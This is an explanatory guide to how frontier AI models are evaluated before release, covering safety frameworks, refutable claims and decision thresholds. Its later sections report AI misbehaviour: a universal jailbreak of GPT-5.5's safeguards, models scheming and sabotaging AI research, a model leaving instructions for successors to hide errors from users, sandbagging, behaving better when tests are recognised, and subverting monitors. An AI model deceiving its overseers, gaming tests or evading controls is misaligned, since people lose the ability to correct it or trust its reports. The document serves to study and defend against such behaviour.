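# Evaluating frontier AI models for release decisions: from question to test to recommendation

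## What a release decision needs from an evaluation

A pre-release evaluation of an AI model is a test, or more often a set of tests, that a developer relies on when deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. The evaluations discussed here concern severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, rather than product quality.

In an invented example, a developer wants to sell a new model with autonomous coding tools, which would let it write, run and correct programs without a person approving each step. Management asks the evaluators whether it can go ahead. This is a release question, the informal question that a decision-maker asks about a model, and it nearly always amounts to "is it safe to ship?" The evaluators answer with a benchmark score, reporting that the model solves 82% of a standard set of programming problems.

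Management can do very little with a score of 82% on repairing software libraries. Repairing a library and breaking into a company's network both take programming skill, but no one knows how to convert the score into a probability of a break-in, so it doesn't identify a harm. The score also comes without the test conditions, such as whether the model had one attempt or ten, whether it could use a terminal, and whether the developer had switched off the refusals that customers would meet. The biggest problem is that nobody decided in advance whether 90% would stop the release or 70% would allow it, so the score is compatible with any decision.

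In its announcement *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judges that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, both without a human directing each step. The judgement may be wrong, but a company can act on it because it identifies a harm and the conditions under which that harm could occur. It also had a consequence, since OpenAI had already tied this level of ability to stronger safeguards.

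### The basic terms

Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models.

One model name covers many checkpoints, which are the versions a developer saves during and after training. Google DeepMind counts checkpoints as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. An evaluator needs a stricter definition, because the checkpoint tested may not be the one customers get. Google DeepMind addresses this by checking later versions for a material gain in ability and repeating the full assessment if the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

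What a checkpoint can do depends on its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model that fails at an intrusion in a chat window may succeed with a terminal and a few hundred turns. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harm, such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. The system under test consists of the checkpoint, scaffold, tools, safeguards and compute budget. A result holds for that system, and applying it to another, such as the same checkpoint with better tools, requires a further argument.

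A threat model is a described path from a model's behaviour or capability to a specific harm. For the invented coding model, someone of modest skill might point the model at a hospital's network, and the model would carry out the parts of the intrusion that this person could not. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability levels to required safeguards or decisions. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires a response. Thresholds follow from threat models. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

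Companies often publish a system card, a report that includes evaluation results, when they release a model. System cards vary a good deal in how useful they are to outsiders. They can give few details of how a company reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies adopt such documentation unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list in the system card, readers have little basis for judging what the results mean for the release decision.

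### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators test separately whether a model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, and whether anything would stop it.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one from October 2024, when Newton Cheng of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated. Evaluators running such a test put effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Google DeepMind adds scaffolding and extra compute to approximate the systems that other people will probably build with the model. Refusals are a problem in these tests because they lower the score, and an attacker might be able to remove them.

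Tests of propensity measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, such as whether it lies about its work or takes on things outside its assignment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal beyond the task. He also said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. This is a bigger problem for propensity than for capability, because one successful intrusion proves that a model can carry out an intrusion, but a thousand honest answers in a laboratory do not prove that the model will be honest elsewhere.

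Tests of safeguards measure what refusals, classifiers and monitoring stop. Testers act as attackers, typically by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal for the company's own staff to find potential jailbreaks more effectively than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Some outside evaluators also assess a company's safety protocols as a whole.

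How much each kind of test matters depends on the threat model. If a capability test shows convincingly that the model cannot do the harmful thing, the decision needs little more evidence, and Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its capability levels. If the model can do it and the worry is misuse, the decision depends on the safeguards. The model's good propensities are of little help because the harmful intent comes from the person misusing it. Propensities matter more when the worry is that the model might act against its developer's wishes on its own. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It may accept a model at that threshold, provided that security is adequate, because the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would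 make it dangerous. The number of jailbreaks a customer can find has almost no bearing on that judgement.

### How safety frameworks began

Testing for dangerous capabilities became an organised activity around 2023. Beth Barnes had left OpenAI the summer before, partly because she felt a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* follows the group she founded, which worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic on safety tests. The group began as ARC Evals inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023. Barnes warned that lawmakers and executives might be relying entirely on tests that did not yet exist.

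METR also proposed the idea of a safety framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the proposal to 2023 and the first such policy to September of that year, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise recommends that companies specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations are not in place. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024.

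That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve cover safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds against which an evaluator can compare test results (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not). Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

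### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, from the first version on, this commitment had included a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic defends this change as a response to a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

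Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective from July 2026, retains capability thresholds, including one for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on "a strong argument" for safety and on periodic Risk Reports, in which it weighs the overall risk of its models against their benefits. An evaluation under this policy is therefore evidence in an argument, and its result no longer triggers a set response automatically. This approach suits a young science, but Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

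OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more mechanical. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, so this is the natural threshold for a case like the invented coding model. The 2025 text has no finished standard for Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified one. That gap became a practical problem with Astra, and *Path to Astra* includes OpenAI's account of the safeguards that Critical requires.

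Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, of April 2025, is the latest that OpenAI is known to have published, but it may be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face and with Astra close to the Critical level. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* builds on the Preparedness Framework and explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, sets out safeguards for research and for use inside the company, as well as for release outside it.

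Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, in some areas, lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In weighing misuse, the company also considers what other public models can do. A release adds less risk if a competitor already offers the same ability with weaker protections, so the same test result could count against a release one month and not the next.

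### Who asks, who tests and who decides

The developer's management usually asks the release question, and it has commercial reasons to want a yes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints, a company in a race can use "motivated reasoning" to persuade itself to cut testing a little short. This is the main reason to separate the people who test from the people who decide.

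Even so, companies do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran Cheng's hacking trials, and OpenAI (2025) describes a preparedness team that identifies, forecasts and quantifies frontier capabilities. A few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide, including METR and Apollo Research, bring specialist knowledge and a different view of what might go wrong. Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a network of ten nations and an arrangement that let developers volunteer their models for testing.

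Since September 2026, some outside evaluators have also worked inside AI companies. Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access much like that of employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Working this closely with a company makes evaluators less independent. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products, but has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an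 incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

None of these testers makes the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming that body. An evaluator's report therefore goes to people who have other things to weigh and may overrule it, and a vague finding is easy to overrule.

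Regulators have so far asked mostly for published policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable risk tiers. But the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators, and in September 2026 NPR found no law that required them. That may change, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

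### From the question to a recommendation

Getting from the release question to a useful answer takes six steps, and their order matters. Established risk management follows a similar order. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its scope and its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any risk.

In the invented example, the evaluators first replace the question "can we release it with coding tools?" with a claim, which is a statement about a named system under stated conditions that evidence could show to be false. They might claim that this checkpoint, with these tools and this compute budget, completes a simulated network intrusion in fewer than 5% of attempts. Before testing, they agree with the developer on a decision rule, which specifies the action that follows from each result. If they set the rule after seeing the results, either side could fit it to the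 outcome it preferred. They then secure access to the system named in the claim, and may need a version that doesn't refuse requests and more time than the developer first offers.

The evaluators design and run the test only at this point. A low success rate does not by itself establish the claim, because the model may have failed because a tool was broken, or because it recognised the simulation as a test and did not make a full attempt. The evaluators check for such problems before relying on the result. Finally, they recommend releasing the model, restricting it, mitigating the risk first, or delaying release. A restricted model can still be released to some users. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a Critical rating to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws and released it to a small group of vetted customers, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity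 rating*.

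## Turning the question into a claim that a test can refute

No test result obliges anyone to answer "no" to the question "is it safe to ship?", and more testing won't change that. Suppose the invented coding model breaks into a simulated network. The developer can reply that the network was unusually weak, or that customers will have fewer tools, and either reply might be right. Evaluators do better to have this argument before the test, by writing a claim and agreeing with the developer on what would refute it, meaning an observation that nobody could accept while still holding the claim.

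### The parts of a claim

The first thing to write down is the decision the company faces, such as whether to sell a model to the public, let its own staff use it, or keep training it. These decisions expose different people to different versions of the model, so a claim written for one will usually be the wrong claim for the others.

The harm named in the claim comes from the threat model. "Cyber misuse" is too broad to test, but "theft of data from an organisation's network" is narrow enough. This narrower claim leaves out much else, including email fraud and attacks that only knock a website offline. The evaluators should list such omissions next to the claim, because a manager who hears that the model passed its cyber test will otherwise assume that the test covered them.

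The actor is whoever would cause the harm. If this is a person of modest skill, the evaluators need to know whether the model supplies the skill the person lacks. An experienced criminal group already has the skill, so the evaluators need to know how much time or money the model saves it. The actor may also be the model itself, working against its developer's wishes, in which case the evaluators can't limit the test to things a person would think to ask for.

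Next, the evaluators describe the system under test in enough detail for another team to rebuild it, and they choose what to compare it with. Two entries in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the company's findings on individual models, show why the comparison matters. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In December 2025, Apollo found that OpenAI's gpt-5.2-thinking was broadly comparable to other recent frontier models in its capability and propensity for scheming, and that it was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. A much higher score than those of the other models would refute the first claim but not the second. And if the other models were already dangerous, the first claim could be true of a dangerous model. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than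 previous models and that it also outperformed Apollo's human baselines. These two comparisons have different implications for a release.

A claim also needs a time period, because it goes out of date. A test run in March measures what the model could do with the scaffolds available then, but outsiders keep improving scaffolds after a release.

Finally, the evaluators describe the observation that would refute the claim, preferably one they could find in the test records. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators now have to scrutinise an agent's entire trajectory, the record of every step it took, and not just the outcome, because an agent with tools may have taken a shortcut. Suppose the model copies the protected file, but only because whoever built the simulation left a password in a public folder. The developer will object that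 this doesn't count, and may be right, although real administrators leave passwords in public folders too. The evaluators should decide whether such cases count before anyone knows how often they happen.

### Four levels, from "dangerous at hacking" to a measurement

People can agree on all these parts and still mean different things by "hacking". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, address this problem with a political science measurement framework from Robert Adcock and David Collier. Social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and ideology. The framework has four levels, and we can take "dangerous at hacking" through all of them.

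The background concept is everything people mean by the phrase. A security engineer may think of finding unknown flaws in software, a hospital manager of criminals who lock patient records and demand a ransom, and a police officer of a teenager who gets step-by-step advice. No single test could cover all of these meanings.

The systematized concept is the specific definition the evaluators choose. They might define dangerous hacking as the ability to start from an ordinary user's account on one computer, gain control of other machines on the network, and copy out protected data, all without human help. One definition is often not enough. Wallach and colleagues' example definition of demeaning text still covers a broad range of meanings, so they break it down into linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal or a disease. Evaluators can likewise break the hacking definition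 down into steps that an observer can recognise, such as finding other machines, obtaining passwords and moving from one machine to the next.

The measurement instrument is whatever the evaluators use to produce results. For hacking, it includes the simulated networks, the instructions to the model, and the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The measurements are the individual results, here a yes or no for each attempt. The success rate that management sees summarizes these results.

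Wallach and colleagues call the move from the first level to the second systematization, and they find that machine-learning researchers tend to skip it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, went almost directly from a high-level definition to an instrument that relied on crowdworkers. Without a systematized concept, the crowdworkers had to use their own ideas of a stereotype, which may have contradicted one another. A hacking benchmark assembled from competition puzzles probably has a similar flaw, since it measures whatever the puzzle writers took hacking to be.

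Writing out the second level also separates two arguments that people tend to confuse. The conceptual argument is about whether the definition captures what the decision-maker is worried about. The hospital manager can join this argument without being able to read the test's code, and may notice that the definition leaves out ransom attacks. The operational argument is about whether the simulated networks and the scoring rule measure the concept as the evaluators have defined it. This is called construct validity, and it needs its own checks. Wallach and colleagues expect the framework to often reveal an evaluation's shortcomings, but they warn that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy. They also advise against simply giving models the competency tests that people take.

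### The claim in the invented example

In the invented example, the evaluators replace the developer's question with this claim:

> The checkpoint proposed for release, with its coding tools and with its safeguards switched off, completes a simulated network intrusion in fewer than 5% of attempts.

They then fix the meaning of each term in writing. All the details below are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the evaluators write down |
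|---|---|
| Decision | Public sale of the model with autonomous coding tools |
| Harm and actor | Theft of data from an organisation by a person of modest skill, who names a target and leaves the model to work |
| Checkpoint | The exact version that the developer proposes to sell |
| Tools | The scaffold that customers will get, with a command line and ordinary network-scanning software |
| Safeguards | Off: no classifiers, and a variant of the checkpoint that does not refuse |
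| Compute limit | 10 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text) |
| Task population | Simulated office networks of 20 to 50 machines, with known but unrepaired flaws and nobody defending them |
| Success | The model copies a marked file from a protected server to a machine outside the network |
| Comparison | None: 5% is a fixed limit, whatever other models can do |
| Period | Six months, or until the developer changes the checkpoint or the tools |

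The claim is about a rate, so a true success rate of 5% or more would refute it, but a single successful intrusion would not. The evaluators know which rate they are estimating, although they can only estimate it from a limited number of attempts.

Two of the details matter more than they seem to. The rate is an average over the task population, so a model could average 4% by failing on 24 of every 25 networks and succeeding every time on the other. If the weak networks resemble those of small clinics, the average understates the risk to those clinics. The rate is also per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 4% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The claim can therefore be true of a model that would probably get a patient attacker into a network. This doesn't make it a bad claim, but "fewer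 than 5%" doesn't mean that an attacker will almost certainly fail.

### Listing the assumptions and justifying them

A model's failure on a test supports a conclusion about safety only under certain assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish those assumptions and defend them. In the paper's account of current practice, a company works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company takes some action. If it fails, the company infers, usually without saying so, that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. The paper identifies three assumptions behind this inference.

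One assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant path to harm. The invented claim covers only intrusion over a network, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has the model write a script for deceiving the hospital's telephone help desk. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for human misuse if they can find every path that malicious people could find. This is difficult when those people work for a state. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about an AI system acting autonomously, since it may find paths that humans do not.

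The evaluators also assume that the proxy task is a good measure, which requires that success at the proxy be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. The invented model might fail nearly all its intrusions because it always gets stuck on the same step, one that a person of modest skill could do for it. The model would then pass the test even though the two together could break into the hospital. So the evaluators have to argue that the person could not supply the missing step, or change the task to allow some human help.

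The remaining assumption is that elicitation was adequate. For misuse, evaluators can defend it by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack. For example, they can use a model without safety training and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), while the public has only monitored access. For autonomous harm, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. They could fail because they don't know the best elicitation method or because the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Barnett and Thiergart currently see no clear way to justify the assumption for autonomous harm.

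A genuine success by the model doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions, but the reassuring result a developer hopes to get from a pre-release test depends on all of them.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the justifications and that regulators stop development where the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they ask that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They acknowledge that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous harm, so a regulator who applied this severe standard literally might have to halt frontier development altogether. A developer who thinks this is too much still has good reason to write a list of the assumptions, because it takes little effort and shows critics exactly which premise to attack. Evaluators can list only the assumptions they have noticed, which is a reason to let outsiders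 review the list. Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations are worth running when the assumptions fail, because the results are still informative. They object only to using those results to argue that the system is safe.

### From the bare model to the deployed system

Evaluators who test one system and draw conclusions about another also assume that the results carry over. Chen and colleagues warn that results at one level do not necessarily carry over to the next. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer over their tasks when they used AI agents. The agents' ability in the laboratory had not predicted what would happen when people worked with them.

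Safeguards can make a deployed system weaker than the bare model by stopping some requests, but customers can make it stronger by adding tools, spending more on compute and stepping in when the model gets stuck. A low success rate in the test therefore applies to the deployed system only if deployment gives the attacker nothing useful that the test lacked. The invented claim is therefore about the model with safeguards off and coding tools on. If the model rarely succeeds under those conditions, adding refusals should not make it succeed more often.

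A high success rate with the safeguards off refutes the claim that the model lacks the ability. The developer then needs a second claim, that the safeguards keep attackers from using that ability, and this claim must describe the safeguards that customers will encounter. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, which would let users get round the safeguards and reach the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI says that it addressed the problem, and that its own external testers confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not test that final configuration properly.

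AISI therefore had strong evidence against the safeguards it had attacked, but no comparable evidence about the ones OpenAI launched. For the launched safeguards, outsiders depended on developer assurance, a statement by the developer that they could not verify. Transformer concludes that nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 is safe to release and that there is only OpenAI's word for it. This is slightly too strong, because the external testers' work is also some evidence, although OpenAI commissioned that work and reported its result.

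### When the decision is not about release

Some risks arise before release, so a claim about only the finished model doesn't cover them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, that starts a rogue deployment inside the company or tries to poison its successor, either of which could happen long before launch. Apollo also argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the breach at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to work inside AI companies itself, but that doesn't affect its point about timing.

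For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed AI companies periodically rather than at the launch of a particular model, because some risks precede release. Apollo Research cites the report to make a related point, that how a company runs and supervises a model can affect the risk as much as the model itself does. For example, the risk can depend on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour.

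A periodic assessment changes almost every part of the claim. The decision is whether the company can keep using its models internally under its present arrangements. The actor is probably a model, or an employee misusing one, and the system includes the company's monitoring and procedures as well as a checkpoint. The period might be the months since the last assessment. A suitable claim is that, during a given quarter, no model in internal use could have started a rogue deployment without the company noticing. An evaluator could refute this by finding a group of internal deployments that nobody was monitoring and a model able to exploit the gap, even without catching a model misbehaving.

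Evaluators can also use simulation to test the model's side of such a claim. AISI has been developing ways to simulate how models might behave when they help with safety research inside AI companies. It used these simulations to test whether four Anthropic models tended to sabotage that research: pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Here the actor is the model, and the harm is that future models could end up less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Applying the results to a real company still requires assuming that the model behaves the same way there as in the simulation.

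If the decision is whether to continue training, the claim has to be about a model that doesn't exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual approach, which is to look for precursor capabilities, abilities that evaluators expect to appear before the dangerous one. For the invented model, a precursor might be stealing passwords from a single machine. If the model can't do that, the developer trains it further and tests again. This works only if the precursor must come first, and early enough that a test can be run before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no one can rigorously justify either assumption at present, because evaluators lack methods for predicting the order and timing. A claim about further training is therefore weaker than a claim about release, even when the test is just as good.

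### Apollo Research's four claims at OpenAI

In November 2026 Apollo Research set out to assess four claims about OpenAI's models that depend heavily on what happens before release. Apollo's announcement of 16 November, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Its task is to find out whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. Apollo calls such attempts subversion.

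Apollo Research had settled on this question a few weeks earlier. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) first notes that people have used "scheming" for a range of phenomena, then narrows the term to subversion of this kind. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, Apollo moved from a background concept to a systematized one before choosing its instruments.

Apollo's announcement lists four areas as "whether" questions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a version in which they are claims, apparently in OpenAI's wording:

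1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (attacks by testers) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

An evaluator could refute the claim about training by finding episodes in which a model earned a higher reward because it had evaded or weakened a control. Reports of odd behaviour alone would not refute it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This counts against the claim only if the training process rewarded it and if deceiving a user amounts to subverting a control mechanism. The evaluators need to decide whether such deception meets that definition before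 they examine the records.

The claim about evaluations is the easiest to test as OpenAI words it, because one credible attempt at subversion in any of a finite set of tests would refute it. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "strong" test, since a model can pass any number of weak ones. Under Apollo's more ambitious October wording, evaluations should *suggest that the model does not have a propensity* for subversion. This also covers the model's behaviour outside the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The testers also have to avoid asking for the behaviour. If they instruct a model to disable its monitor and it complies, they learn about its abilities and obedience but little about its propensities.

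The claim about internal use is a universal negative, meaning a claim that something never happened. A single logged attempt would refute it, but confirming it is much harder, because however many clean cases an evaluator examines, there could still be a bad one that nobody has examined. The claim about training is also a universal negative. Both claims concern the past, so in principle an evaluator could go through every record. In practice, there are too many records to read, they may be incomplete, and a successful act of subversion is precisely the sort of event that might not appear in them.

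The claim about detectability is that if a model reasoned its way to subversion, someone could tell. Evaluators can create that condition themselves. They could train or instruct a model to plan subversion, mix its written reasoning with ordinary records, and see whether the monitors flag it. A miss would count against the claim, and so would a real act of subversion, discovered some other way, that left no trace in the model's reasoning. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. In October Apollo wanted developers to be able to claim that subversive reasoning *would be detected*, whereas in the November version it would be *detectable*. The November version is a weaker claim, because a plan that a specialist could find after a week of searching is detectable even if the company's monitors would have missed it.

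Evaluators can make the universal negatives easier to test by narrowing them. They could claim, for example (with invented numbers), that a search of all the logs from two named models over three months found no attempt at subversion, using a method that had caught nine out of ten planted attempts. This is a weaker claim than "models have not attempted subversion", but a reader can see how much weaker, and another team could refute it by searching the same logs. It also shows that the claim about internal use depends on the one about detectability, because a search that finds nothing is good evidence only to the extent that the searcher can recognise subversion.

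Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three areas, each including the questions it could not assess, of which there may be several. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A narrower pilot could leave the claims neither refuted nor supported.

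## Fixing the threshold and the decision rule before testing

Suppose the invented coding model completes 6% of its simulated intrusions, and nobody has agreed what a result above 5% would mean for the release. The product team points out that 5% was just a round number and argues that 10% is a more sensible limit, since skilled human intruders do far better. The model is under 10%. This argument isn't dishonest, but the team could have made a similar one about any result. At 11%, it would have found reasons for a limit of 15%. An evaluator who dislikes the product could likewise decide after a result of 4% that hospitals deserve a limit of 3%. In both cases, people choose the limit to support the decision they prefer, so the test has no influence on it.

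Evaluators avoid this by agreeing on the decision rule with the developer before anyone has seen a result. The rule has to cover both clear outcomes and awkward ones, such as a tool breaking halfway through the test. Agreeing early also gives the developer time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that safeguards against biological and advanced cyber risks can take a lot of time and money to build. A developer who learns the threshold only at launch will probably not have them ready.

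Evaluators may discover during a test that the rule they fixed in advance is a bad one. They can change it for the next test, recording the change and their reasons in writing. For the current test, they should also report what the old rule would have required, so that readers can see what difference the change made.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The 5% limit is a capability threshold, so it concerns what the model can do and leaves open how much harm would follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such limits with risk thresholds, which set the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. A risk threshold for cyber misuse might be that the chance of criminals using the model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

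Other industries already use such numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

Risk thresholds are attractive because they directly address what people worry about. A company can meet a risk threshold by any means that works, whereas a capability threshold may commit it to a particular safeguard before anyone knows whether that safeguard is the right one. Koessler and colleagues also expect risk thresholds to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and to make people more likely to act on risk estimates.

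To apply a risk threshold, someone has to estimate the risk. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and on failure modes that engineers understand well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier AI has no comparable history and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Incentives are also a problem, because a company that must stay under a risk limit gains from a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

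A developer could have arrived at the invented 5% threshold as follows. Suppose it will accept at most 10 additional successful intrusions over the six months the claim covers, and the threat model predicts 200 serious attempts with the model against networks of the kind tested. The risk reaches that limit if the model succeeds in 10 of the 200 attempts, or 5%. If the threat model had predicted 2,000 attempts, the threshold would have been 0.5%. The threshold for the model's capability therefore also depends on a guess about how often people will try to misuse it.

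The threshold also depends on value judgements. Koessler and colleagues list three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. They also say that risk thresholds tend to favour total welfare over other principles such as fairness, though a regulator can correct for this. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. The invented evaluators could likewise set a lower limit for networks that resemble those of small clinics. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to make these choices, since the public would bear most of the harm.

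Policies and laws also use compute thresholds and outcome thresholds. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. Such a compute threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to harm, so it works best for deciding which models need a closer look. The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome thresholds, used by Meta, which start from an intolerable outcome and scenarios leading to it. The evaluator then tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

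### Safety buffers and early warnings

A model may cross a threshold between two tests, and customers may get better performance from it than the evaluators did. Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, which is the margin between the level they think is dangerous and the lower level at which they act. The evaluators in the invented example might require a success rate below 3% because they expect better scaffolds to add up to two percentage points within six months.

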